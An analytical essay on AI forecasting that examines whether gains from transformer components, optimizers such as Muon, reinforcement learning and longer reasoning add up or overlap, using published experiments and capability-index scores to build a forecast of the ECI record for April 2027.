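The best-known test on modern networks appears at first to show that multiplying gains is badly wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small, modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 0.5%, so these are very weak models.

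| Modern component | What it replaces | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step | Normalization afterward | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalize | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Inverse square-root schedule | Less than 1.05 |

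Normalization rescales the signals inside the network, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Gundlach and colleagues count the two normalization changes as one, which makes four improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold joint gain in efficiency. To test this, they trained a "Retro" transformer with all four improvements reverted. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one, which is 23% of the predicted gain on a log scale.

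They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The measured gain was a factor of 7.9, against a prediction of 21.7, or about two thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale. This reflects the same shortfall as the first comparison. The prediction multiplies the four separate gains by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, a factor of about six that is also part of the measured total. Multiplication therefore overestimates the gain by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons. The share is higher in the second only because the prediction and the measurement both include that factor of six.

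| Comparison | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Share of predicted log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer, from fitted curves | 3.55 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Retro to modern transformer, from individual training runs | 3.55 | 2.7 | 78% |
| LSTM to modern transformer, from fitted curves | 21.7 | 7.9 | 67% |

The middle row comes from a footnote. Gundlach and colleagues obtained the joint gain of 1.33 from curves fitted to models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, each trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The separate gains came from models of a single size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. When they calculated the joint gain from individual training runs, it was 2.7. That is arguably the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also come from individual models, and it leaves a much smaller shortfall.

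Whether the test adds techniques or removes them matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues measured each separate gain by removing a component from the modern model, while the interaction formula requires adding each technique to a model that has neither. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, so their finding that the improvements are sub-multiplicative doesn't show that they are substitutes. Suppose a base model scores 40%, either technique alone raises the score to 50%, and both together raise it to 80%. Adding either technique alone gives 10 points, so the joint gain of 40 points is twice the sum of the separate gains, and the techniques are complements. Removing either one from the full model lowers the score by 30 points, and the sum of 60 is larger than the joint gain, which makes the same techniques look like substitutes.

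Two techniques are always complements if the losses from removing each one separately add up to more than their joint gain. With four techniques, this is likely but not certain, and settling it would require testing Retro transformers with one modern component each. Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation also describes complements. They compare their test to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and the swap would then exaggerate how much of the progress in cars came from the engine.

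Their numbers contain an example. Normalizing after the attention step cost a factor of 1.87 in an otherwise modern model, while reverting all four improvements cost only 1.33 on the fitted curves. Once the model had the old normalization, reverting the other components seems to have made it better. (With the joint gain of 2.7 from individual runs, this is no longer true.)

A forecaster therefore needs to know how a developer measured its gains. If the developer removed techniques one at a time from a finished model, multiplying the measured gains can greatly overestimate the techniques' combined effect. If it added each technique separately to its current model, this experiment gives no reason to expect a combined gain smaller than the product, and the true combined gain could be larger.

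### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The contest is one of the few places where outsiders can follow dozens of pretraining improvements. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to 3 minutes by January 2025, and *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific discovery, reports a record of 95.2 seconds.

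The sequence of records can't show by itself whether techniques add up. Each entrant measures a new change on top of all the earlier ones, so the speed-ups multiply to the total by definition. Testing whether they add up requires measuring the same technique in two different settings, which is possible for Muon, an optimizer that came out of the contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), flukeskywalker rearranged the accumulated changes to compare Muon with the standard optimizer, AdamW, in a modern, tuned network.

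| Change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| Improving Muon | 24.9 min | 22.3 min | 1.12 |
| Dividing Muon's extra work among the processors | 15.2 min | 13.1 min | 1.16 |
| All three of these steps | | | 1.63 |
| Replacing AdamW with Muon in the modern network | 10 min 15 s | 6 min 7 s | 1.68 |

Muon sped up training by almost the same factor over the three record steps as in the modern network, so its gain was close to additive on a log scale. Measured in minutes, it looks like a substitute for the other improvements, because it saved 11.2 minutes over the record steps but only 4.1 in the modern network. The agreement between the speed-ups may be partly luck, because the two networks that flukeskywalker compared also differ in how they handle their outputs. Each optimizer seemed to work better with a different arrangement,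 and flukeskywalker could not quickly remove this difference by tuning.

Some speedrun gains should multiply, because training time equals the number of steps times the time per step. If one technique cuts the steps by 20% and another cuts the time per step by 20%, training takes 64% of the original time, unless one technique interferes with the other. Aster set its record by cutting the time per step. It rewrote low-level code to load memory more efficiently and avoid repeated calculations, which reduced training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

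Other engineering gains depend entirely on another technique. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant lists a faster routine for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which saved about a second. The routine speeds up a calculation that Muon performs, so it would save nothing with AdamW. The post's estimated savings from 16 changes sum to 28 seconds, while the record fell by about 35 seconds. Some of the changes could be complements, but the estimates are rough, and the difference may just come from rounding and from tuning that the list leaves out.

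Techniques can also stop being useful once others are added. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Over about 10,000 runs, Anthropic's agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agent then removed components one at a time and adjusted some of the remaining settings. This saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human entry, because some of the components were harmful. The final version left out two refinements of Muon that the other agent, built on an OpenAI model, kept in its best entry of 2,950 steps.

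The same thing appears across many more entries in another contest, Parameter Golf, in which competitors try to get the best predictions from a model with a tight limit on its size in bytes. *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyzes 1,430 scored submissions, which together improved the best score by 13.6%. Most of the gains that competitors reported were smaller when remeasured among strong submissions, and only a few techniques had an independent effect. This suggests that many of the techniques were substitutes for one another, though some of the shrinkage probably has other causes. The starting model was deliberately simple, so early techniques got credit for fixing obvious weaknesses, and competitors are more likely to report gains inflated by luck.

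The clearest claim that improvements add up comes from an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He let an agent try about 700 modifications to the training of a 12-layer model, and about 20 of them lowered its loss. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that these improvements were additive and carried over to a 24-layer model, where they cut training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is an average speed-up of only 0.6% per change. The effects of small changes to a smooth function nearly add up, unless the changes correct the same fault. If the agent tested each modification on top of those it had already kept, it would have discarded any that corrected a fault already fixed, because they would have shown no gain. The result is good evidence that a patient search can collect many small gains, but it is of little help in predicting whether the gains from two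 large changes that two teams developed separately would add up.

### Retuning, bottlenecks and ceilings

Much of the disagreement about how techniques combine may be due to tuning. Changing one part of a training recipe can shift the best value for other settings, such as the learning rate. An experimenter who adds technique B to a model tuned for technique A may find no gain and conclude that the two are substitutes, when B would have helped at a lower learning rate. Prime Intellect saw that its agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and abandoned promising ideas as a result.

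Poor tuning of the baseline causes the opposite error. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Earlier work had claimed that several of them trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but many of the gains were smaller against a well-tuned AdamW. Better AdamW settings alone could provide part of the speedup credited to the new optimizers, so a developer that had already tuned AdamW well would gain less by switching.

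The measured gain from a technique can depend heavily on a single setting, such as batch size. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, when the model processed 64 sequences per step. Above 128 sequences, SGD performed so badly that they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with it. The measured gain from AdamW therefore depends partly on how well the experimenter tuned SGD.

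Full retuning takes a lot of compute because each technique that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations. Ten techniques give 1,024 recipes, and each needs its own search for good settings, so researchers take shortcuts. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned its optimizers on models of 124 million and 210 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to models of 583 million and 720 million. If the best settings change with size in a way that the extrapolation misses, some optimizers will look worse in the larger models because their settings were poorly chosen.

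Even with perfect tuning, the gains from two techniques overlap if both address the same bottleneck. The contestant's post on the speedrun describes an example. In an ordinary transformer, several attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens) often end up looking only at the previous token. This wastes attention, so the contestant added a low-compute component that mixes a little of each token into the next. A second technique that also passed on the previous token would then add little, however well it worked on an ordinary transformer.

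Ceilings are a weaker explanation for shortfalls in pretraining gains than in benchmark gains. In the earlier power-law example (with a floor E of 0.6, b of 0.05 and a starting loss of 1.0), one doubling of efficiency lowers the loss by 0.0136 and two lower it by 0.0268, which is 98% of the sum of two separate drops. The floor therefore makes techniques look like slight substitutes when measured by loss, but it can't produce shortfalls as large as those Goodman found for sentence types or word triggers.

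### From small models to frontier models

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones forecasters care about. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers needed about 10¹⁵ operations to reach a loss of 5.3, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty billion times as many. The results can apply to models that large only if the separate gains and their interaction change little with scale.

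Scale can also be treated as a technique, in which case the four models are small and large versions of the old recipe and the new one. On this test, new optimizers and scale are substitutes. Wen and Hall found that the fastest optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The optimizers thus kept just 28% of their log gain over a twelvefold increase in size. If that decline continues, the gain at the frontier is negligible. However, *Aster* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a large commercial model, with Muon, so at least one developer thought the optimizer worth using at scale.

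The transformer and scale are strong complements because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' power-law fits, the loss above the floor scales as compute to the power of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer. At the smallest scale, the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a large training budget for 2023, a similar step is equivalent to using 352 times as much.

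The four later improvements changed the exponent much less, from −0.089 in the Retro transformer to −0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible and the gains as independent of scale. If the difference is real, though, it would roughly double the joint gain over a ten-million-fold increase in compute. A difference too small to notice in the experiment could therefore matter at the frontier. So could an interaction too small to notice, since they measured the interaction only in small models.

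This dependence on scale also explains much of their disagreement with the standard historical estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The improvements from 2014 to 2023 would have had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold.

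Ho and colleagues fit their estimate to the results of complete models, in which any overlap between techniques has already had its effect, rather than multiplying the gains of separate techniques. They assume that each year's progress multiplies the value of compute by the same factor for small and large models. Overlap between techniques therefore doesn't make their estimate of 22,000 too high, but finding that the largest gains depend on scale undermines the use of a single number for models of all sizes. They raise this concern in their paper and point out that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

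For the same period, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3,360 times at 2023 compute budgets. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers. A factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 from improvements that don't depend on scale. If the gap between the fitted exponents of the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes 22,000. At the scale of their own experiments, they estimate total progress of only about 76 times, even after including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only part of their weights for each token. They got that figure by multiplying all the gains together, although their own test gives reason to distrust this method.

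Neither total should be used directly to forecast the next model, because a rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same technique, which makes them twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve after the first model compared with ordinary transformers. Applying the 63% to a company that already uses the technique would mean predicting gains from better algorithms when the company was only adding compute. The experiments also leave out changes to the training data, which Patel and Han consider the main source of recent pretraining progress, so they don't show whether data and architecture improvements combine the way the four architectural changes did.

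Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty. Karpathy expects frontier laboratories to have agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales, though he says this is "a lot more complex at scale" (Fortune, 2026). His own agent worked with only 630 lines of code. A company that works this way measures each surviving technique on top of the current recipe, so it can safely multiply the gains. Outsiders usually see only the total. For instance, OpenAI's steep drop in loss in 2026 may combine two years of separate improvements, and the published curve doesn't show how much each one contributed.

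How much the question matters depends on the size of the gains. Suppose a developer announces two new techniques, each of which makes its current model 1.5 times as efficient on its own. If the gains multiply, the next model is 2.25 times as efficient, which equals about ten months of progress at the historical rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. If the second technique keeps only two thirds of its log gain, as Goodman's sentence types did, the next model is 1.97 times as efficient, or about eight months of progress. If the two techniques are full substitutes, it is 1.5 times as efficient, or about five months of progress.

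## Whether pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add up

Improvements can also interact across the stages of training. A new flagship often has a better base model, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than its predecessor. A forecaster who has estimated each gain separately still has to estimate their combined effect, and three hypotheses lead to different estimates.

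Reinforcement learning may be more effective on a better base model. It can only reward attempts that succeed, and a stronger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more of the hard problems. If so, a model that improves both pretraining and reinforcement learning should perform better than a forecast that adds the separate gains would predict.

Another view is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model could already do. Pachocki comes close to this view when he writes that developers' methods are "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. The base model would limit how well the finished model could perform, and further training would bring it closer to that limit. A new model would benefit fully from a better base, but extra reinforcement learning would add little if the previous model was already near its limit.

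The third hypothesis is that longer reasoning substitutes for a larger model. A large model may be able to answer immediately a question that a smaller one has to work through in many steps. If so, a model that is larger and also reasons for longer should improve by less than the sum of the two separate gains. All three hypotheses could be partly true, since they concern different pairs of improvements.

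### GPT-4o, o3 and the missing fourth model

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but very different abilities. Faisal reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index, the AECI. The model between them, o1, has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 142.5. Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

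OpenAI could therefore add 22 points without a better base model, at least as measured by loss. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not. The base models may differ as well. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says OpenAI probably built o3 on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 can take in far more text at once than GPT-4o, which could help with long reasoning while barely changing the average loss on a sample of code.

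The pair can't show whether pretraining and further training interact, because that requires scores for a second base model with and without the same further training. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, provides one of those two scores.

| | Loss of about 0.90 | Loss of about 0.876 |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning training | GPT-4o: 127 | GPT-4.5: 137 |
| Reasoning training like o3's | o3: 149 | Never released |

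The missing model would score 159 if the gains add up in AECI points, and 149 if the better base added nothing. Redwood Research thought that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because the model's size made this inconvenient. GPT-4.5's modest score is therefore weak evidence about how much a better base model adds after reinforcement learning.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, both reasoning models, come close to filling the gap. thezvi read OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 about the same loss as GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2 on Epoch's public ECI. A similar drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came with a gain of 10 AECI points, or roughly 8 ECI points. (This conversion uses Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 39.9 points on the AECI and 32.5 on the ECI.) The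 gain from a better base model therefore seems to have been about a third smaller for the reasoning models.

But OpenAI also improved other things in the meantime, over nine months for GPT-4.5 and about four for GPT-5.5. If that work added half a point a month, the drop in loss added about 3.5 points both times, which would make the gains additive. Since each ECI score can also be off by a few points, the comparison can't distinguish mild substitutes from mild complements, but it shows no sign of a large interaction.

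### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, its gains should run out unless the base model improves. Researchers have tested this by letting a base model attempt each problem *k* times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is correct, a measure called pass@k. They then compare its score with that of the same model after reinforcement learning.

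*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares base models from several open families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

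Given enough attempts, a base model can solve more problems than its trained version. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

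*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reached a different result by training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weak, which is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always does more for a stronger base.

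Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition and common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in coding, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

The two sides may disagree less than their results suggest, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would thus produce successes that a few hundred samples from the base model would almost certainly miss.

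Whether such a gain counts as new ability hardly matters for the next release. Most benchmarks score a single attempt, so turning a rare success into a common one raises the score either way. The distinction matters more several releases ahead, because a ceiling set by the base model would eventually stop the gains. Redwood Research left that question open in 2025, but guessed that performance on software tasks would keep rising fairly smoothly for at least another hundredfold to thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

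### Whether a better base model makes reinforcement learning worth more

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of different sizes. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that scores follow an S-curve:

score(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, S₀ is the score before it, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A much larger model given the same training had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

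In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes from one family on mathematics. The larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of examples. This advantage grew more slowly as the models got bigger, so extrapolating it to frontier models would be risky.

The interaction between the two improvements depends on A − S₀, the distance from the starting score to the ceiling. A higher ceiling alone doesn't make them complements, because a larger model also starts from a higher score. If reinforcement learning takes a small model from 30% to 60% and a large one from 40% to 70%, both gain 30 points, so the improvements are additive even though the large model has the higher ceiling. Faster learning is better evidence for complements, since a developer with a fixed budget may stop long before either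 model reaches its ceiling.

Comparing the histories of whole companies is a much rougher test. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still active in November 2026, suggests that the separate ECI speed-ups of OpenAI and Anthropic both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Each company's pace roughly doubled, which added more points a year for Anthropic because it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before its change. If reinforcement learning had added a fixed number of points a year to pretraining progress, both companies should have gained the same amount.

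This is what we would expect from complements, but the two companies surely differed in how much reinforcement learning they did and how well. Many observers instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist objects that nobody proposed this explanation for OpenAI's earlier and very similar speed-up, when agents were much weaker.

Whether the gains add up can depend more on the length of the tasks than on the techniques. Suppose a model fails at 10% of steps, and a better base model and more reinforcement learning each halve this error rate. Together they reduce it to 2.5%. The table gives the chance of completing tasks of different lengths, assuming that one wrong step ruins the task.

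| Steps in the task | Neither improvement | One improvement | Both | Interaction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | −2.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 78% | −7 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 8% | +7 |

The same two improvements are substitutes on short tasks and complements on long ones. Each improvement roughly doubles the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, from about 7 steps to 14 and then 27, so the gains multiply on the time-horizon scale. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes and their errors are not independent. Still, two improvements that overlap on a nearly saturated benchmark may not overlap on week-long software projects.

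### Ord's separation of training from longer reasoning

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the previous version, which users call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Figures Anthropic published later support this assumption. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, although their AECI scores are 140 and 133.

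Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and got a nearly straight line. He then measured how far below that line the older model scored at its own answer length. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
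|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI split the gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. They compared the older model to the reasoning model with its thinking mode off. Even in that mode, the reasoning model's written working was about twice as long as the older model's, so the share credited to training included some of the gain from longer reasoning.

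Ord's shares indicate how much of the gain depends on extra computation that the developer has to provide every time someone uses the model. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as many tokens. The shares don't show that longer reasoning would have produced 82% of the gain without reinforcement learning. Ord argues that training taught the model to make productive use of long reasoning.

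Treating his figures as three of the four models in an interaction test makes this clearer. On MATH level 5, reinforcement learning alone adds 6 points, and reinforcement learning with longer reasoning adds 34. The missing model is the old one with 30 times as many tokens. If those tokens would add *g* points, the interaction is

34 − 6 − *g* = 28 − *g*.

If the old model would only ramble without improving its score, *g* is zero and the two are very strong complements. If it could gain 28 points by itself, for example by answering many times and taking the most common answer, the two are additive. We can't determine *g* from Ord's data, but it was probably well below 28, since developers would otherwise have had little reason to train models to reason at length.

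This interaction occurs in the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, and later steps look different. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times as many tokens. In his comparison, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. If more training shifts the whole line by a fixed distance without changing its slope, the gains are additive in the logarithm of compute. Ord noticed that the slope usually stayed the same across models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. His estimates are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts.

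Most new flagship models now replace a model that already reasons, so the near-additive pattern applies to them. A forecaster who assumed the large interaction from 2024 still held would overestimate the improvement.

### Turning long reasoning into training data

Ord concluded that further gains would be expensive to use, because they would depend on ever longer reasoning. The writer Gwern Branwen had already replied to this kind of argument in January 2025. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, remove the dead ends and train the next model on what is left. The next model can then reach the answer in fewer steps, so the developer pays for the long search once instead of at every use.

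If this works well, what one generation of models gains from longer reasoning, the next gains from training. Anthropic already trains on model-generated text. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra has an estimated time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4, which is also consistent with this explanation. But other training improvements could account for the rise, and the method works best where a computer can check the answers.

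Forecasters risk counting the same gain twice. Suppose a model scores 5 points higher when its reasoning is ten times as long, and the developer then trains its successor on those long solutions. The successor may start 4 points higher but gain only 1 or 2 points from the same extra reasoning. A forecaster who adds the full 5 points again will overestimate the successor's score.

Growing token counts can also make progress look more dependent on longer reasoning than it is. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more compute partly because they take on larger tasks. A model that writes ten times as many tokens to finish a project ten times as long is using the same amount of reasoning for each part. The post concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in reasoning. Ord's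 comparison avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions.

### Longer reasoning in place of a larger model

Researchers have tried to measure gains made after pretraining by the extra training compute needed to match them. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tool use, and generating several answers and selecting one. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

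The review collected published results and ran no experiments, so it could not test whether such gains multiply, for example whether two fivefold gains make a 25-fold gain. Some of the techniques overlap. A prompt that asks a model to think step by step helps one that would otherwise answer at once, but it does little for a model that has learned to reason before every answer. A forecaster who multiplied the 2023 gains and applied them to a reasoning model would count the improvement from step-by-step reasoning twice.

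Ord cites two estimates, by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI, that using about 1,000 times as much compute per answer has the same effect as using 100 times as much in training. A developer can therefore choose between a larger model and a smaller one that reasons for longer. But training and reasoning are substitutes, as defined here, only if a larger model gains fewer points from the same extra reasoning. If instead every tenfold increase in training compute adds 6 points and every tenfold increase in reasoning adds 4, a developer can trade one for the other but still gains all 10 points by increasing both tenfold.

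Longer reasoning probably helps a larger model less than a smaller one on problems that the larger model can already solve quickly. On problems too hard for either model to solve quickly, the larger one may gain more from the extra time because it makes fewer mistakes. These opposite effects could cancel out in an index that mixes both kinds of problem, so the index could show almost no interaction between model size and reasoning time even if individual benchmarks showed large ones.

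### METR's explanation for the missing break in the ECI

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own version of it, the METR Capability Index, showed a comparable change. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5 in a METR research note, *Possible explanation for trend-break discrepancies*.

According to Techkoll's summary, models may also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes, as seems to have happened between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's models have relied on better token use and better base models to different degrees over time. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress can raise the score. An index could therefore have risen steadily while OpenAI first improved how its models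 used tokens and later improved the base models.

METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the whole organization's view. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models suggest that it is incomplete if the two sources add up. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the AECI score rose by 27.4 points, from 149 to 176.4. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (10 points for a drop of 0.028), the lower loss alone should have added 50 points, about 23 more than the actual rise. Astra would have to be much worse than o3 at using tokens to account for the difference, and nothing suggests that it is.

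Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points probably came from improvements other than lower loss. If half did, the fall in loss between o3 and Astra accounts for 25 points, which leaves only about 2 points for 19 months of work on reinforcement learning and reasoning. That is still hard to believe, given how much OpenAI and its competitors invested in both.

The shortfall could arise because better base models and better reasoning are substitutes on this index. It could also arise without any interaction between the two, if each further drop in loss raises the index less than the one before. Or a larger share of code in the training data may have exaggerated the drop in loss. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations because OpenAI has not disclosed an otherwise similar model that uses the old base.

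Whatever the cause, predicting that OpenAI's unreleased model will gain the 10 points that came with a similar drop in loss at GPT-4.5 would probably be too optimistic. The earlier estimate of 5.6 points, from the line through o3 and Astra, already includes typical progress in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a forecaster should go higher only with evidence that OpenAI has improved the later stages faster than usual.

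## Putting the estimates into one forecast and scoring it

Suppose someone wants to forecast the highest ECI score on April 1, 2027 among models that anyone can sign up to use. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on November 9, 2026. The probabilities below are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### The central estimate

April 1 is 143 days after the release of Fable 5.2. Starting from Fable 5.2's score and adding 14 points a year, the record rises by 5.5 points to 179.5. Extending Epoch AI's line through the 13 earlier record-setters instead gives only 173.4 for April 1, which is less than Fable 5.2 already scores. Starting from the latest record was also more accurate in the earlier backtest on Fable 5.2.

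The estimate of 179.5 is for a record-setting model released on April 1 itself. The model holding the record on any given day has usually been out for some weeks, and between September 2024 and June 2026 the average was about a month. A month of progress adds 1.2 points, so the central estimate falls to 178.3.

Anthropic's disclosures provide a rough check on the trend-based estimate. The best model it was using internally in November led Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points on the AECI. Fable 5.2 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 49.4 points on the AECI and 44 on the ECI, so the internal model's lead is worth about 6 ECI points. If Anthropic sells that model by April 1 without improving it further, the ECI record will be about 180. This is less than two points from the trend-based estimate, which uses mostly different information.

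### Adding the release lag and the pace

The release lag affects the forecast only if the lag changes. Anthropic's recent lag was about three months. At the trend rate, a lag two months shorter would add 2.3 points to the forecast, and one three months longer would subtract 3.5.

A reasonable set of probabilities is 20% for the shorter lag, 55% for no change and 25% for the longer lag. The longer lag gets more weight than the shorter one because Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to sell. It gets only 25% because a delay at one company won't hold back the record if a rival releases a better model. The three cases give forecasts of 180.6, 178.3 and 174.8, and their weighted mean is 177.9.

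The pace of improvement is uncertain too. The record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year. Since June 2026 it has risen at nearly 28 points a year, but some of that comes from changes in the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 by late October and Astra's to 169 by November, though neither model had changed. Subtracting two or three points for such changes brings the pace since June closer to 21 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. This forecast therefore assigns a probability of 50% to the long-run trend of 14 points a year, 35% to 21 points, and 15% to 28 points.

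| Points gained per year | Lag two months shorter (20%) | Lag unchanged (55%) | Lag three months longer (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (50%) | 180.6 | 178.3 | 174.8 |
| 21 (35%) | 184.0 | 180.5 | 175.2 |
| 28 (15%) | 187.3 | 182.6 | 175.6 |

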